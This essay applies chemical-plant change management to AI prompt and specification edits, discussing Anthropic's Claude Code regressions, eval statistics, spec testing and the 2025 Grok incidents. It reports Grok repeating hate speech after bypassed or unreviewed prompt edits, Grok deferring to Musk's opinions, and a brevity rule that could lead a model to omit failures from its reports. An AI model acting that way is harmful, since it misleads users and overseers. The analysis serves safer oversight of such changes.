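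The first change, which lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, was more a misjudgment of what users would accept than a testing failure. Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts, and at the high setting it sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. The company decided this was a good trade, but its users disagreed. It made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, so it restored the high default. A larger eval would have measured the loss in intelligence more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown whether users would accept it.

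The second change introduced a bug. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead it deleted the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic to reproduce internally. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

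Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew the code was faulty, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the newer model would raise on ordinary work. The result suggests that reviewers need to see the systems around a change as well as the changed lines.

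The third change edited the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, and Anthropic added a line telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep "final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail". (A tool call is a step in which the model acts, for example by opening a file or running a test.) Anthropic shipped the edit with Opus 4.7 after several weeks of testing showed no regression.

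Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The first two overlapped for 12 days. The third began six days after the fix for the second, so users could easily have mistaken the new problem for the old one. Anthropic had started investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evals nor its own use of the product reproduced the reported problems. A plant that changed its feed, catalyst and temperature in the same month would have similar trouble finding the cause of a fault. A log of every change, with its dates and the users it reached, would at least have given the investigators a list of possible causes.

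Anthropic found the harm from the length limits by removing one line of the prompt and measuring the effect, a method called ablation. It used a broader set of evals than it had before launch, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line immediately. It doesn't say whether the drop was three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score.

Some users had gathered their own evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had shifted from researching first toward editing first. Her data came from real sessions, so it avoided the mismatch with deployment that bench tests have, but it couldn't show what caused the shift. InfoQ also reports that a Reddit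 user found brevity instructions still in the prompt after the reversal. The phrases this user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the line Anthropic withdrew, so they may have come from other instructions.

Anthropic has since built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and has told its developers to restrict a change meant for one model to that model. It will run a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will continue its ablations. If a change might reduce intelligence, the company will watch it for a soak period before going further, and will roll it out gradually. More of the staff will also use the exact public build instead of the version for testing new features. Of these controls, this one most directly addresses the kind of mismatch seen at CONDEA Vista, and its main drawback is some inconvenience to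 the staff.

### A change form for the length limits

Anthropic could have used OSHA's five matters to question the length limits before April 16. The entries below draw on Anthropic's published account and add the questions it leaves open.

1. **Technical basis.** Opus 4.7 is wordy, which uses more output tokens. Anthropic also believes that the wordiness makes the model smarter on hard problems, so the author has to explain why cutting the text would leave the code as good as before. Anthropic gives no reason for choosing 25 and 100. The line also reached Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and a tendency peculiar to Opus 4.7 is no reason to change the prompt for those two.
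2. **Impact on safety and health.** The model may write worse code. It may also leave something out, such as the fact that two tests still fail or that it deleted a folder. The review should name a test for each of these, including one that counts how often the final message mentions a failure.
3. **Modifications to operating procedures.** Other lines in the prompt may already ask for brevity, or may ask the model to explain its plan. Some users have their own written instructions that call for detailed explanations. The author has to find these texts and decide which should prevail.
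4. **Necessary time period.** Anthropic was also reducing wordiness through training and through the design of the product, so the line might soon become unnecessary. The form should give a date on which someone removes it and measures the result.
5. **Authorization.** The approver should be someone other than the author and should see separate results for all three models.

The first entry, the technical basis, would probably have helped the most. Anthropic had a reason to want shorter text, which is easy to mistake for a reason to expect that shorter text would do no harm. Writing out the technical basis forces the author to explain why the change should do no harm. In this case it would also have suggested the right test, which is to compare the two prompts on hard problems, where Anthropic thought the length helped.

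### Guide words

Reviewers tend to think of the failures they have seen before. The chemical industry's best-known remedy is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the 1970s. As a US Department of Energy handbook describes it (DOE, 2004), a team divides the process into small sections called study nodes and states what each is meant to do. It then combines a short list of guide words with the quantities that matter in each section. "No" and "flow" give "no flow", and "more" and "temperature" give "high temperature". For each deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards, and recommends action if the safeguards look too weak. It describes the consequences as if active protections such as relief valves had failed.

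The method also works on written instructions. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard, includes a study of a procedure for sounding the horn in a train yard, and has extra guide words for timing and sequence. A team can therefore treat each sentence of a system prompt as a node. The table applies the guide words to Anthropic's line, which was intended to make messages shorter while keeping the code equally good. The deviations are examples a team might have thought of, and only the one for "as well as" matches what Anthropic reported.

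| Guide word | Possible deviation | Possible harm | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The model ignores the limits | Long messages continue, and the prompt holds a useless line | Count words per message |
| More | The model also shortens its code comments, tests or error handling | Code that works today and is hard to repair | Compare the number of tests written per task |
| Less | The model obeys at first, then drifts in long sessions | Users see inconsistent behavior and report it as random | Measure message length at turns 5, 50 and 200 |
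| Reverse | The model makes extra tool calls, each with its own 25 words | Longer waits and higher costs, the opposite of the aim | Count total tokens per task |
| Other than | The model applies the limit to a document the user requested | A 100-word design plan where the user needed ten pages | Ask for long documents |
| As well as | The limits combine with other lines that ask for brevity | A loss that neither line causes alone | Remove the lines separately, then together |

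Reviewers should take the most care with the deviation for "more", because a user may not notice missing tests for months. They should apply DOE's rule about failed protections and assume that nobody reads the output closely. One Reddit user, quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but goes unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), which adapts HAZOP to machine learning, notes that the method assumes problems arise only when something deviates from the intended design. That is reasonable for a plant that has run safely for years, but a new instruction has no such history and may do harm because the model follows it exactly. If the model used its messages between tool calls to plan the next step, a 25-word limit on those messages would make its code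 worse even if the model obeyed it perfectly. Reviewers of a prompt should therefore begin with an "as intended" row, which the standard method lacks, and ask what harm the instruction would do if the model followed it.

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) also warns that the exercise's success depends greatly on the analysts' ability and how well they work together, and that the number of deviations can become unmanageable. DOE estimates that even a small system takes one to three days of meetings, plus two to six days of documentation. No company will spend that long on one sentence, but three people could apply half a dozen guide words to it in perhaps an hour, which is short compared with the weeks Anthropic spent on testing. This would produce a list of things that the team would still have to measure.

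### How many tasks a test needs

A test can match deployment perfectly and still miss a regression because it is too small. Suppose a coding agent completes 70% of its tasks under the old prompt and 67% under the new one. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, a standard formula gives the number needed to detect the fall:

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

Here n is the number of tasks for each version, p₁ is the old success rate (0.70), p₂ is the new one (0.67), and d is the difference between them (0.03). The terms p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) are the variances of a single pass-or-fail result under the old and new prompts. Variance measures how much results scatter by chance, and it is largest when the agent succeeds half the time.

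The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where the two terms reflect the error rates the company is willing to accept. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two prompts are really equal, the test will raise a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the fall is real, the test will detect it four times in five. This gives n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2211) / 0.0009, or about 3,755 tasks per version. Because d is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

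Many coding evals are much smaller. With 500 tasks per version, the same test would detect the fall only about 17% of the time. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its evals, so outsiders can't tell whether small size explains why weeks of testing found no regression. The earlier evals may also have covered the wrong kind of task. A clean result from a small test is a poor reason to overrule people who have used the model and distrust it, as OpenAI did when it released a GPT-4o update in 2025 despite some testers' doubts.

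Running both versions on the same tasks is much more efficient. Most tasks are so easy or so hard that both versions get the same result, and these tell the company nothing about the difference. The statistician Quinn McNemar made this point about paired data in 1947, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply it to language models. Their variance for the paired difference leads to a second formula:

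n ≈ 7.84 × (q − d²) / d²

The new symbol, q, is the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results. If q is 10% and the net fall is 3 points, then 6.5% of tasks went from success to failure and 3.5% went from failure to success. The formula gives about 860 tasks, each run under both prompts, which is less than a quarter of the earlier number. With 500 tasks, pairing raises the chance of detecting the fall from 17% to about 57%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally, because it adds power without requiring more data. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a fuller formula that accounts for running each task several times.

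The 10% comes from models that engineers had compressed or otherwise altered to run faster. Editing a prompt is a different kind of change and might alter the results of more tasks. If q were 20%, the company would need about 1,730 tasks. It can estimate q from a trial run of a few hundred tasks before deciding on the size of the full test.

Some differences in test results would appear even if nobody had changed the prompt. Kübler and colleagues cite work in which the accuracy of reasoning models moved by up to 9% under technical changes that in theory have no effect, because tiny rounding differences accumulate. A company should therefore first run the old prompt twice and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, comparing two samples from the same model, and sets its margins in advance. It also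 treats rewordings of one question as a single group, since they tend to succeed or fail together. Similarly, 40 bugs from the same code repository provide less evidence than 40 independent tasks.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping tasks on which the versions are unlikely to differ, and on one benchmark they cut the sample by almost half. This suits a measure of coding ability but is riskier for safety evals. A model may pass a self-harm test every time until an edit makes it fail, and a company that had dropped the test as uninformative would not detect the failure.

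Using many evals creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. If a company runs 40 independent evals at the 5% level on a harmless change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The standard correction is to require stronger evidence from each eval, which takes more tasks. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evals, reanalyzed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

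Anthropic's 3% drop appeared in one eval out of a broader set, so it could be a false alarm. Both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed the same drop, which makes chance less likely, but not by as much as two separate evals would have, because both models presumably did the same tasks. If the drop was relative, from 70% to 67.9%, confirming it would take about 1,770 paired tasks instead of 860. Anthropic was still right to withdraw the line immediately, because shorter messages were a small benefit to give up and the company could test further with the old prompt in place. Weak evidence of harm is enough to reverse a change when reversing it does little harm, even though evidence that weak would not justify shipping a change.

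### Testing a specification

Reviewers can learn a lot about an edit to a behavior specification before anyone trains a model on it. They can use one published method to check models against the text and another to look for faults in the text itself.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of OpenAI's Model Spec. The grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, uses the Spec and a rubric for each prompt to score every answer five times from 1 to 7. An answer counts as compliant if its median score is 6 or 7. To check the rubrics, the researchers wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and examined every case where the grader disagreed with their labels.

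| Model | Compliance with the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the improvement to changes in the Spec, which the older models never trained on, and the rest to better alignment. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often people make such requests. A gap like the one between 89% and 87% could also arise by chance between two separate samples of 596. The top-scoring model was also the grader. Human-checked rubrics reduce the risk that it favored its own answers, but a second grader from another company would be a better safeguard.

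Guo and Wolfe mention in passing that the Spec alone should in theory be enough for the grader, and that they added rubrics because these made it more accurate. This may be the most useful feature they describe for reviewing a proposed revision, because it suggests a way to test the wording. Whoever drafts a new clause could write 50 cases, have colleagues label the right answers, and give the grader the draft clause with no rubric. Wherever the grader and the colleagues disagree, the wording may not convey what the drafter meant. This takes an afternoon and requires no training. The drafter could also run the current model on the same cases to see how far its behavior is from the new rule and how much training the edit would need.

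The suite currently has too few prompts to test a single clause. It averages fewer than three per clause, and Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view. The prompts are everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model. The March 2026 version covered only text conversations, so it could not have measured the effect of the October decision to let developers override the rule on side effects, which mainly concerns agents that take actions. OpenAI tests such behavior with separate internal evals.

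A compliance score also doesn't measure whether a rule is good. If OpenAI deleted the hardest clause to follow in the Spec, compliance would rise, because the models could no longer break it. This is another reason to grade the models from before and after a revision against both the old and new text.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in the text of model specifications. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Doing what the user asks conflicts with giving sound business advice.

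Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. A model scored every answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation, or spread, of the twelve scores, using whichever value divided the models more. Over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement. They reasoned that models trained on the same clear specification should answer alike, so wide disagreement might point to a gap or contradiction in the text.

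One test used five OpenAI models and the April 2025 Spec, with three models from different companies judging compliance by majority vote. All five OpenAI models broke the Spec on 0.7% of the requests that caused little disagreement among them, and on 9.7% of those that caused the most. In some of these cases, the Spec's rules conflicted. For a request that was risky but might serve legitimate research, helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. But in nine out of ten of the most divisive cases, at least one model gave a compliant answer, so disagreement is more useful for choosing which cases to read than as proof of a fault.

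The judges disagreed as well. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, the model wrote a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as the user had asked. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, and another objected that the omissions made it inaccurate. The Spec didn't specify whether a selective truth counts as factual. These judges had no rubrics, and their disagreement helps explain why Guo and Wolfe thought rubrics were worth writing.

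Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that the list of values came from Claude's conversations, that Claude models did most of the scoring, and that differences in training data may also cause disagreement. The models and the Spec have both changed since, so the percentages apply to the 2025 versions. The method is still useful and would be cheap to run on a draft.

Suppose OpenAI proposes a clause telling the model to warn users before any irreversible action. A team could generate several hundred requests that test the clause alongside each existing rule it might affect, such as those on brevity and on following the developer's instructions. Three judges would grade the same answers under the old text and again under the new. If they agree less often under the new text, the clause is ambiguous, and the requests they disagreed on show where. This resembles a HAZOP in which a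 model proposes the deviations. It can cover far more of them than a team tired from days of meetings, but people still have to read the cases it finds and decide what the rule should be.

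## Who may approve a change, and what stops people bypassing approval

Authorization is the decision to let a change go live, made by someone with the power to refuse it. It differs from review because reviewers describe what may happen, while the approver accepts the risk that remains after review. In 1989 the Center for Chemical Process Safety advised plants to require both "review of the planned deviation, and acceptance of the risks it poses" before any variance. CSB reprinted this advice in its bulletin on the Equilon and CONDEA Vista accidents.

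Suppose a team wants to shorten a coding agent's messages, and reviewers find that the agent will probably complete one fewer task in every hundred as a result. Someone still has to decide whether shorter messages are worth that loss, and answer for the decision if the loss turns out to be larger. If a company doesn't clearly separate reviewing from approving, a reviewer may sign believing that a manager will make the real decision, while the manager takes the signature as proof that the change is safe.

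### Matching the approver to the hazard

OSHA lets employers choose their approvers. CSB advises: "Authorize changes at a level commensurate with risks and hazards." A shift supervisor might approve a small change to an inspection round, while a new way of opening a coke drum would go to a technical manager. Whoever accepts a large risk should be able to delay production or pay for a safer alternative, and junior employees usually can't do either. Less senior staff should approve small changes, partly because a manager who receives fifty requests a day will stop reading them.

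An AI company could set similar levels for a system prompt.

| Edit | Possible approver |
|---|---|
| Opening hours or a product name | None needed; any member of the support team may make the edit |
| Tone or length | The product lead, after seeing the eval results |
| How the model treats named people, elections, self-harm or the use of tools | A safety lead from outside the product team |
| Removal of a safeguard | A senior executive, with the safety lead's written agreement |

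The level of approval required depends on what an edit changes, because its length is a poor guide to the hazard. A one-sentence edit embarrassed xAI in February 2025. Weakening a threshold in a safety policy would need an approver at least as senior as removing a safeguard does, because it also loosens the limits on later models.

The approver should also be someone other than the proposer. People who propose a change already believe it is a good idea. They often gain from it too, by meeting a deadline or closing a complaint, while users bear most of the risk. Even a proposer who would share the risk can sincerely misjudge it, as the Equilon supervisor did when he died carrying out a plan he had helped to make.

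Having a second person approve a change helps little if that person doesn't have an accurate account of it. At CONDEA Vista, the proposer and approver were different people, but the approver had agreed by telephone to a short burst of steam, and the night shift did something different. Whoever approves a prompt should therefore read its final wording and the reviewers' findings.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

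At OpenAI, anyone may propose a change to the Model Spec, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final update. OpenAI says dozens of employees have written parts of the text and many more comment on it, from departments that include research, product, safety, legal and communications. The company was pleasantly surprised that real consensus is often possible, especially when people write down a tradeoff precisely enough to make their disagreement concrete.

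A group that broad will nearly always include people who didn't write the edit, so OpenAI probably gets most of the benefit of separating proposer from approver. The drawback is that if twenty people approve a revision, each can assume that someone else checked the passage on self-harm. The word "often" also leaves it unclear what happens when consensus fails. In its description of the process, OpenAI doesn't name the stakeholders or say whether one of them can block an edit. It also doesn't say whether lowering a rule's authority level, as it did in October 2026 with the rule on side effects, needs more senior approval than correcting an example.

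*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead authors and credits several Claude models among the contributors. Anthropic also sought feedback from outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, according to The Decoder. When the company, its business customers and users want different things from Claude on safety, the constitution gives the final say to "Anthropic's own official processes for legitimate decision-making". It adds that Anthropic has internal mechanisms intended to stop its own official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, and that the company hopes to make its conduct easier for outsiders to trust. That passage doesn't describe the processes or the mechanisms.

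*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, criticizes Claude's constitution for leaving decisions to Anthropic and giving the public no say. Management of change raises a narrower problem, which is that naming Anthropic doesn't identify the person who decided. An investigator who wants to know why a risk was accepted needs a particular person to ask, such as a vice president. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, starts with how and when Anthropic will amend the document, which he calls the first question to ask about any constitution.

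The constitution also says that if a person or group inside Anthropic tries to bypass the official processes for deciding how Claude is trained, overseen and deployed, they stop being legitimate principals, and Claude's priority on safety no longer implies that it should support their efforts. Chemical plants have no counterpart to this provision. It might matter if an employee asked Claude to help evade an approval. It would do little against an unauthorized prompt edit, because the model receives only the text, and an unapproved instruction can look exactly like an approved one.

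A good change form would show the approver's role, whether the proposer may also approve, how the level of approval rises with the hazard, and who can overrule a refusal. Neither company's description includes this information. OpenAI's covers only the Spec, and Anthropic's is too general for an outsider to learn who may edit a live system prompt, where a single person can do the most damage in the least time.

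### The Grok incidents of 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It replies to users publicly on X, the social network Musk also owns, so its mistakes are easy to see.

In February 2025, users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed it. He said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reverted the edit once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved at any point.

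Babuschkin also said that "the system is working as it should", since xAI let users see its prompts. He was partly right, because outside readers did catch the edit, but by then it had begun to affect answers. An approver could have stopped it beforehand. He also explained that the employee came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". A control that depends on company culture will fail first with new staff, which is a constant risk at a fast-growing company.

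For several hours on May 14, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. This time xAI had a code review process, but it admitted that whoever made the change had circumvented it.

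xAI promised three reforms. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

xAI didn't name the editor. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Musk often shares claims like the ones Grok repeated, but it doesn't establish who made the edit. xAI also didn't explain how the editor got around the review, which matters more for preventing another incident. If the editor could write directly to the live prompt, xAI needed to remove that permission, but removing permissions would not have helped if a colleague had approved the edit without reading it.

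In the third and worst incident, on July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI attributed this to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. Engineers had changed code "upstream" of the bot (code that runs earlier and feeds into it), which unexpectedly brought in deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

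xAI used ablations to narrow the cause to three instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that together they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo any hate speech already in the thread.

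xAI's statement, as Engadget quotes it, leaves out whether anyone had reviewed the update. The word "unexpectedly" suggests that if someone did, they missed the problem too. That would be easy to do, because a reviewer reading changes to code might never see sentences stored in another file. A company could require approval for every edit to its prompt file, obey the requirement perfectly, and still have the July incident.

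The developer Ian Bicking, quoted in Willison's *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, called it credulous to blame the prompt, because a prompt tweak can't push other companies' models into Nazism. He thought the incident showed that xAI was less careful about the safety of the model itself. If so, xAI was relying heavily on the prompt to prevent unacceptable output from Grok. By CSB's principle, its prompt edits would then have needed more senior approval than the same edits at other companies.

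Another problem that month arose without any edit. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said "to align itself with the company", according to an xAI statement reproduced in *xAI* (Willison, 2025). The company responded by adding an instruction to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. An approval step could have covered the new instruction, but it couldn't have caught the original behavior, which xAI attributed to the model's reasoning about who had made it.

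### Whether xAI kept publishing its prompts

xAI published its July edits about Musk's opinions on GitHub, as it had promised. But the line about offending people who are politically correct was missing from the published history, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Willison urged the company to make it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

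In November 2025 xAI was still more open about its system prompts than most of its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that xAI regularly releases the full text of Grok's prompts, and finds no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published the prompts for its chat products but left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

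The updates then seem to have stopped. In early 2026, Grok was producing sexualized images of women and children in large numbers. Grok posted that urgent fixes were under way, but the safety guidelines on GitHub were two months old, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*. In April, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. In late May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated summary of xAI's public repository, put the last update six months earlier. xAI apparently kept its promise for about half a year, then let the repository lapse for the six months to late May 2026. It is unclear whether updates have resumed since.

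An old copy could still be accurate if xAI hadn't changed its prompts since. That seems unlikely during a scandal over what Grok would produce, but outsiders can't check, because a company that publishes by hand can change the live prompt without changing the public one.

The lapse is odd because xAI relies heavily on prompts. In its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework of December 30, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards against malicious use, alongside safety training and filters. It says it also uses them to tell its models not to deceive users. The framework's list of what the company may publish includes benchmark results and employee surveys, but no prompts. Since xAI classes the prompt as a safeguard, an edit that weakens it belongs in the bottom row of the table above.

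### Forbidding an edit and preventing it

A sign telling plant operators to keep a valve shut is a rule, and a padlock on the valve is a barrier. The sign only works on people who read it and agree to follow it, while the padlock also stops people who are tired, new or sure they know better. xAI's promise that employees "can't" edit the prompt without review seems to describe a barrier, but the company's May statement gave no details.

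A barrier for system prompts could work as follows.

1. The company keeps the approved prompt in a store that no employee can write to directly.
2. An author submits the exact new text. The software picks the approver according to the subject of the edit and rejects any attempt by authors to approve their own work.
3. After approval, the software records a hash of the text, a short code that changes if even one character does.
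4. Whenever the product assembles instructions for the model, it computes the hash again and looks for it on the list of approved versions. If the hash isn't there, the product falls back on the last approved prompt and alerts the staff.

The second step would have stopped the February edit, whose author asked nobody for approval. It might also have stopped the May edit, depending on how the editor got around the review. If the editor changed the live prompt directly, the first step would have been enough.

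Only the fourth step could have stopped the July incident, because the instructions arrived through a code change. Even that step might have failed, because the word "deprecated" implies that xAI had once used those instructions, so under this system they might already have been on the list. To prevent this, the company would have to remove versions from the list as it retired them.

A technical block on unreviewed edits takes engineering time to build and maintain. A fault in it could delay a fix that users badly need, so urgent edits require a faster route with its own controls. Anyone who can change the block's settings can also get around it. Changing them should therefore also require two people, and should automatically notify someone outside their team.

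### An order from the top

Any approval system has to handle orders from the chief executive, because everyone else answers to that person. A chief executive might, for example, tell an engineer to add a system prompt line that shields a political ally from criticism. There is no public evidence that anyone senior ordered the Grok edits, and xAI denied that Musk was involved in the February one.

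A rule against unreviewed edits is nearly useless when the chief executive orders an engineer to make one. The order looks like authorization, and an engineer who objects has to quote company policy to the person who can rewrite it. A barrier that requires a second employee to approve the text, and records both employees' names, works somewhat better. Either employee might refuse, and having to ask gives the chief executive time to reconsider, so the barrier is good protection against impulsive orders. But it is poor protection against a determined chief executive, because the engineer, the approver and the administrator who could switch it off may all depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

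If the company's procedure lists the chief executive as an approver, the approval barrier may not even slow down a harmful edit. One person proposes it, another with the proper authority accepts the risk, and the harmful line goes live with every required approval. This can happen because authorization establishes who accepted a risk but doesn't make the risk worth accepting.

The chemical industry has had similar trouble with executives' decisions. In March 2007, after the disaster at BP's Texas City refinery, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked OSHA to amend its standard to require a management of change review for reorganizations, staffing changes and budget cuts that might affect process safety. More than six years later, the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) still classed OSHA's response as unacceptable.

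The most useful protections are those the chief executive can't quietly remove. One is an approver whom only the board can dismiss. Another is the automatic publication that Willison proposed, because outsiders would notice if a chief executive ended it. In February 2025, pressure from users, and apparently not from anyone inside xAI, got the instruction about Musk and Trump removed.

A public commitment can help an employee who wants to refuse an edit. OpenAI's promise about objectivity in its own system prompts would cover the case of the political ally, and an engineer could cite it without arguing that the edit was a bad idea. xAI lets employees report departures from its framework anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. But the framework is mainly about malicious use and loss of control and doesn't clearly cover political favoritism, so an employee would probably have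 to argue that the new line misleads users.

Anthropic's mechanisms for restraining its own official channels come closest to addressing this case directly, but they are unspecified. Outsiders can't judge them without knowing who runs them and whether that person can refuse the chief executive and keep the job.

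## Temporary and emergency changes

Review and approval take time, and people feel short of time most when something has already gone wrong. Chemical plants handle this with three overlapping arrangements: temporary changes, emergency changes and variances. A temporary change is meant to be undone by a set date, such as using a hose to carry a liquid while the usual pipe is away for repair. Staff make an emergency change under a shortened procedure because waiting would do harm, and the change may turn out to be permanent. A variance is a planned departure from a set limit, such as running a reactor above its limit for one night.

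An AI company makes a temporary change when it adds a line about polling places to a system prompt for election week. It makes an emergency change when it patches the prompt at midnight to stop dangerous advice. It grants a variance when it lets one launch go ahead without an eval that is broken. The chemical rule would exempt none of these, because it requires employers to address its five matters before any change. OSHA (1992) confirmed this when it adopted the rule. A shortened procedure can cover the five matters briefly, but it can't leave them all until after the change.

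### Why a temporary change needs an end date

Temporary changes "have caused a number of catastrophes over the years", according to OSHA, which wants employers to set a time limit for them and monitor it. When the limit expires, the employer uses the MOC procedure again to make sure that equipment and procedures have returned to their original condition. Reviewers also need the time limit to judge the hazard, because a hose that is safe for a weekend may fail over a winter.

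LACC's chemical plant in Westlake, Louisiana, had trouble with a reactor that treated spent caustic, a corrosive waste liquid. As a short-term measure, the plant stored the liquid in portable tanks, but the trouble continued and it kept using them. On April 11, 2020, an operator opened a valve to clear a hose, and the pressure threw caustic onto her through the tank's unsecured hatch. LACC's written procedure for the task didn't include securing the hatch. She needed about two minutes to reach a safety shower, although the site's own rules required one within 25 feet. People tend to tolerate a missing shower beside equipment they expect to be gone soon. CSB's *Incident Reports* (2025) lists the continual use of the tanks as a contributing factor.

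OSHA sets no maximum period for temporary changes. The fertilizer company Mosaic allows six months in its *EHSS-Management of Change Program* (2024). It grants an extension only if the reviewers and approvers all agree. When the extension runs out, staff must restore the original condition or apply for a permanent change. Requiring the same people to agree again is sensible because whoever asks for an extension has usually grown used to the temporary arrangement.

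The Center for Chemical Process Safety's (CCPS) 1989 advice on variances, which CSB reprinted, calls for a fuller record. The request should explain the planned deviation, the reasons for it, how long it will last, the control measures, and the implications for safety, health and the environment. A manager senior enough for the risk should then approve it. The plant should also document the variance so that everyone affected has the same understanding of what it permits. That last requirement might have mattered most at CONDEA Vista, where the night shift had only a one-line note about steam.

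### The Flixborough explosion

In 1974 the Nypro works at Flixborough, England, made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. One section of the plant passed cyclohexane, a liquid much like gasoline, through six reactors in a row at 155 °C and about 125 pounds per square inch. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before it, so the liquid flowed downhill. *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the Department of Employment's report of the official inquiry, gives the fullest account of what happened there.

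On the evening of March 27, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, and the next morning they saw that the crack was about six feet long. Managers and engineers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and restart. Only one of them, an area engineer, was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked or whether the other five were cracking too. The rest saw the bypass as a routine plumbing job, and nobody at the meeting noticed that its two ends would be at different heights.

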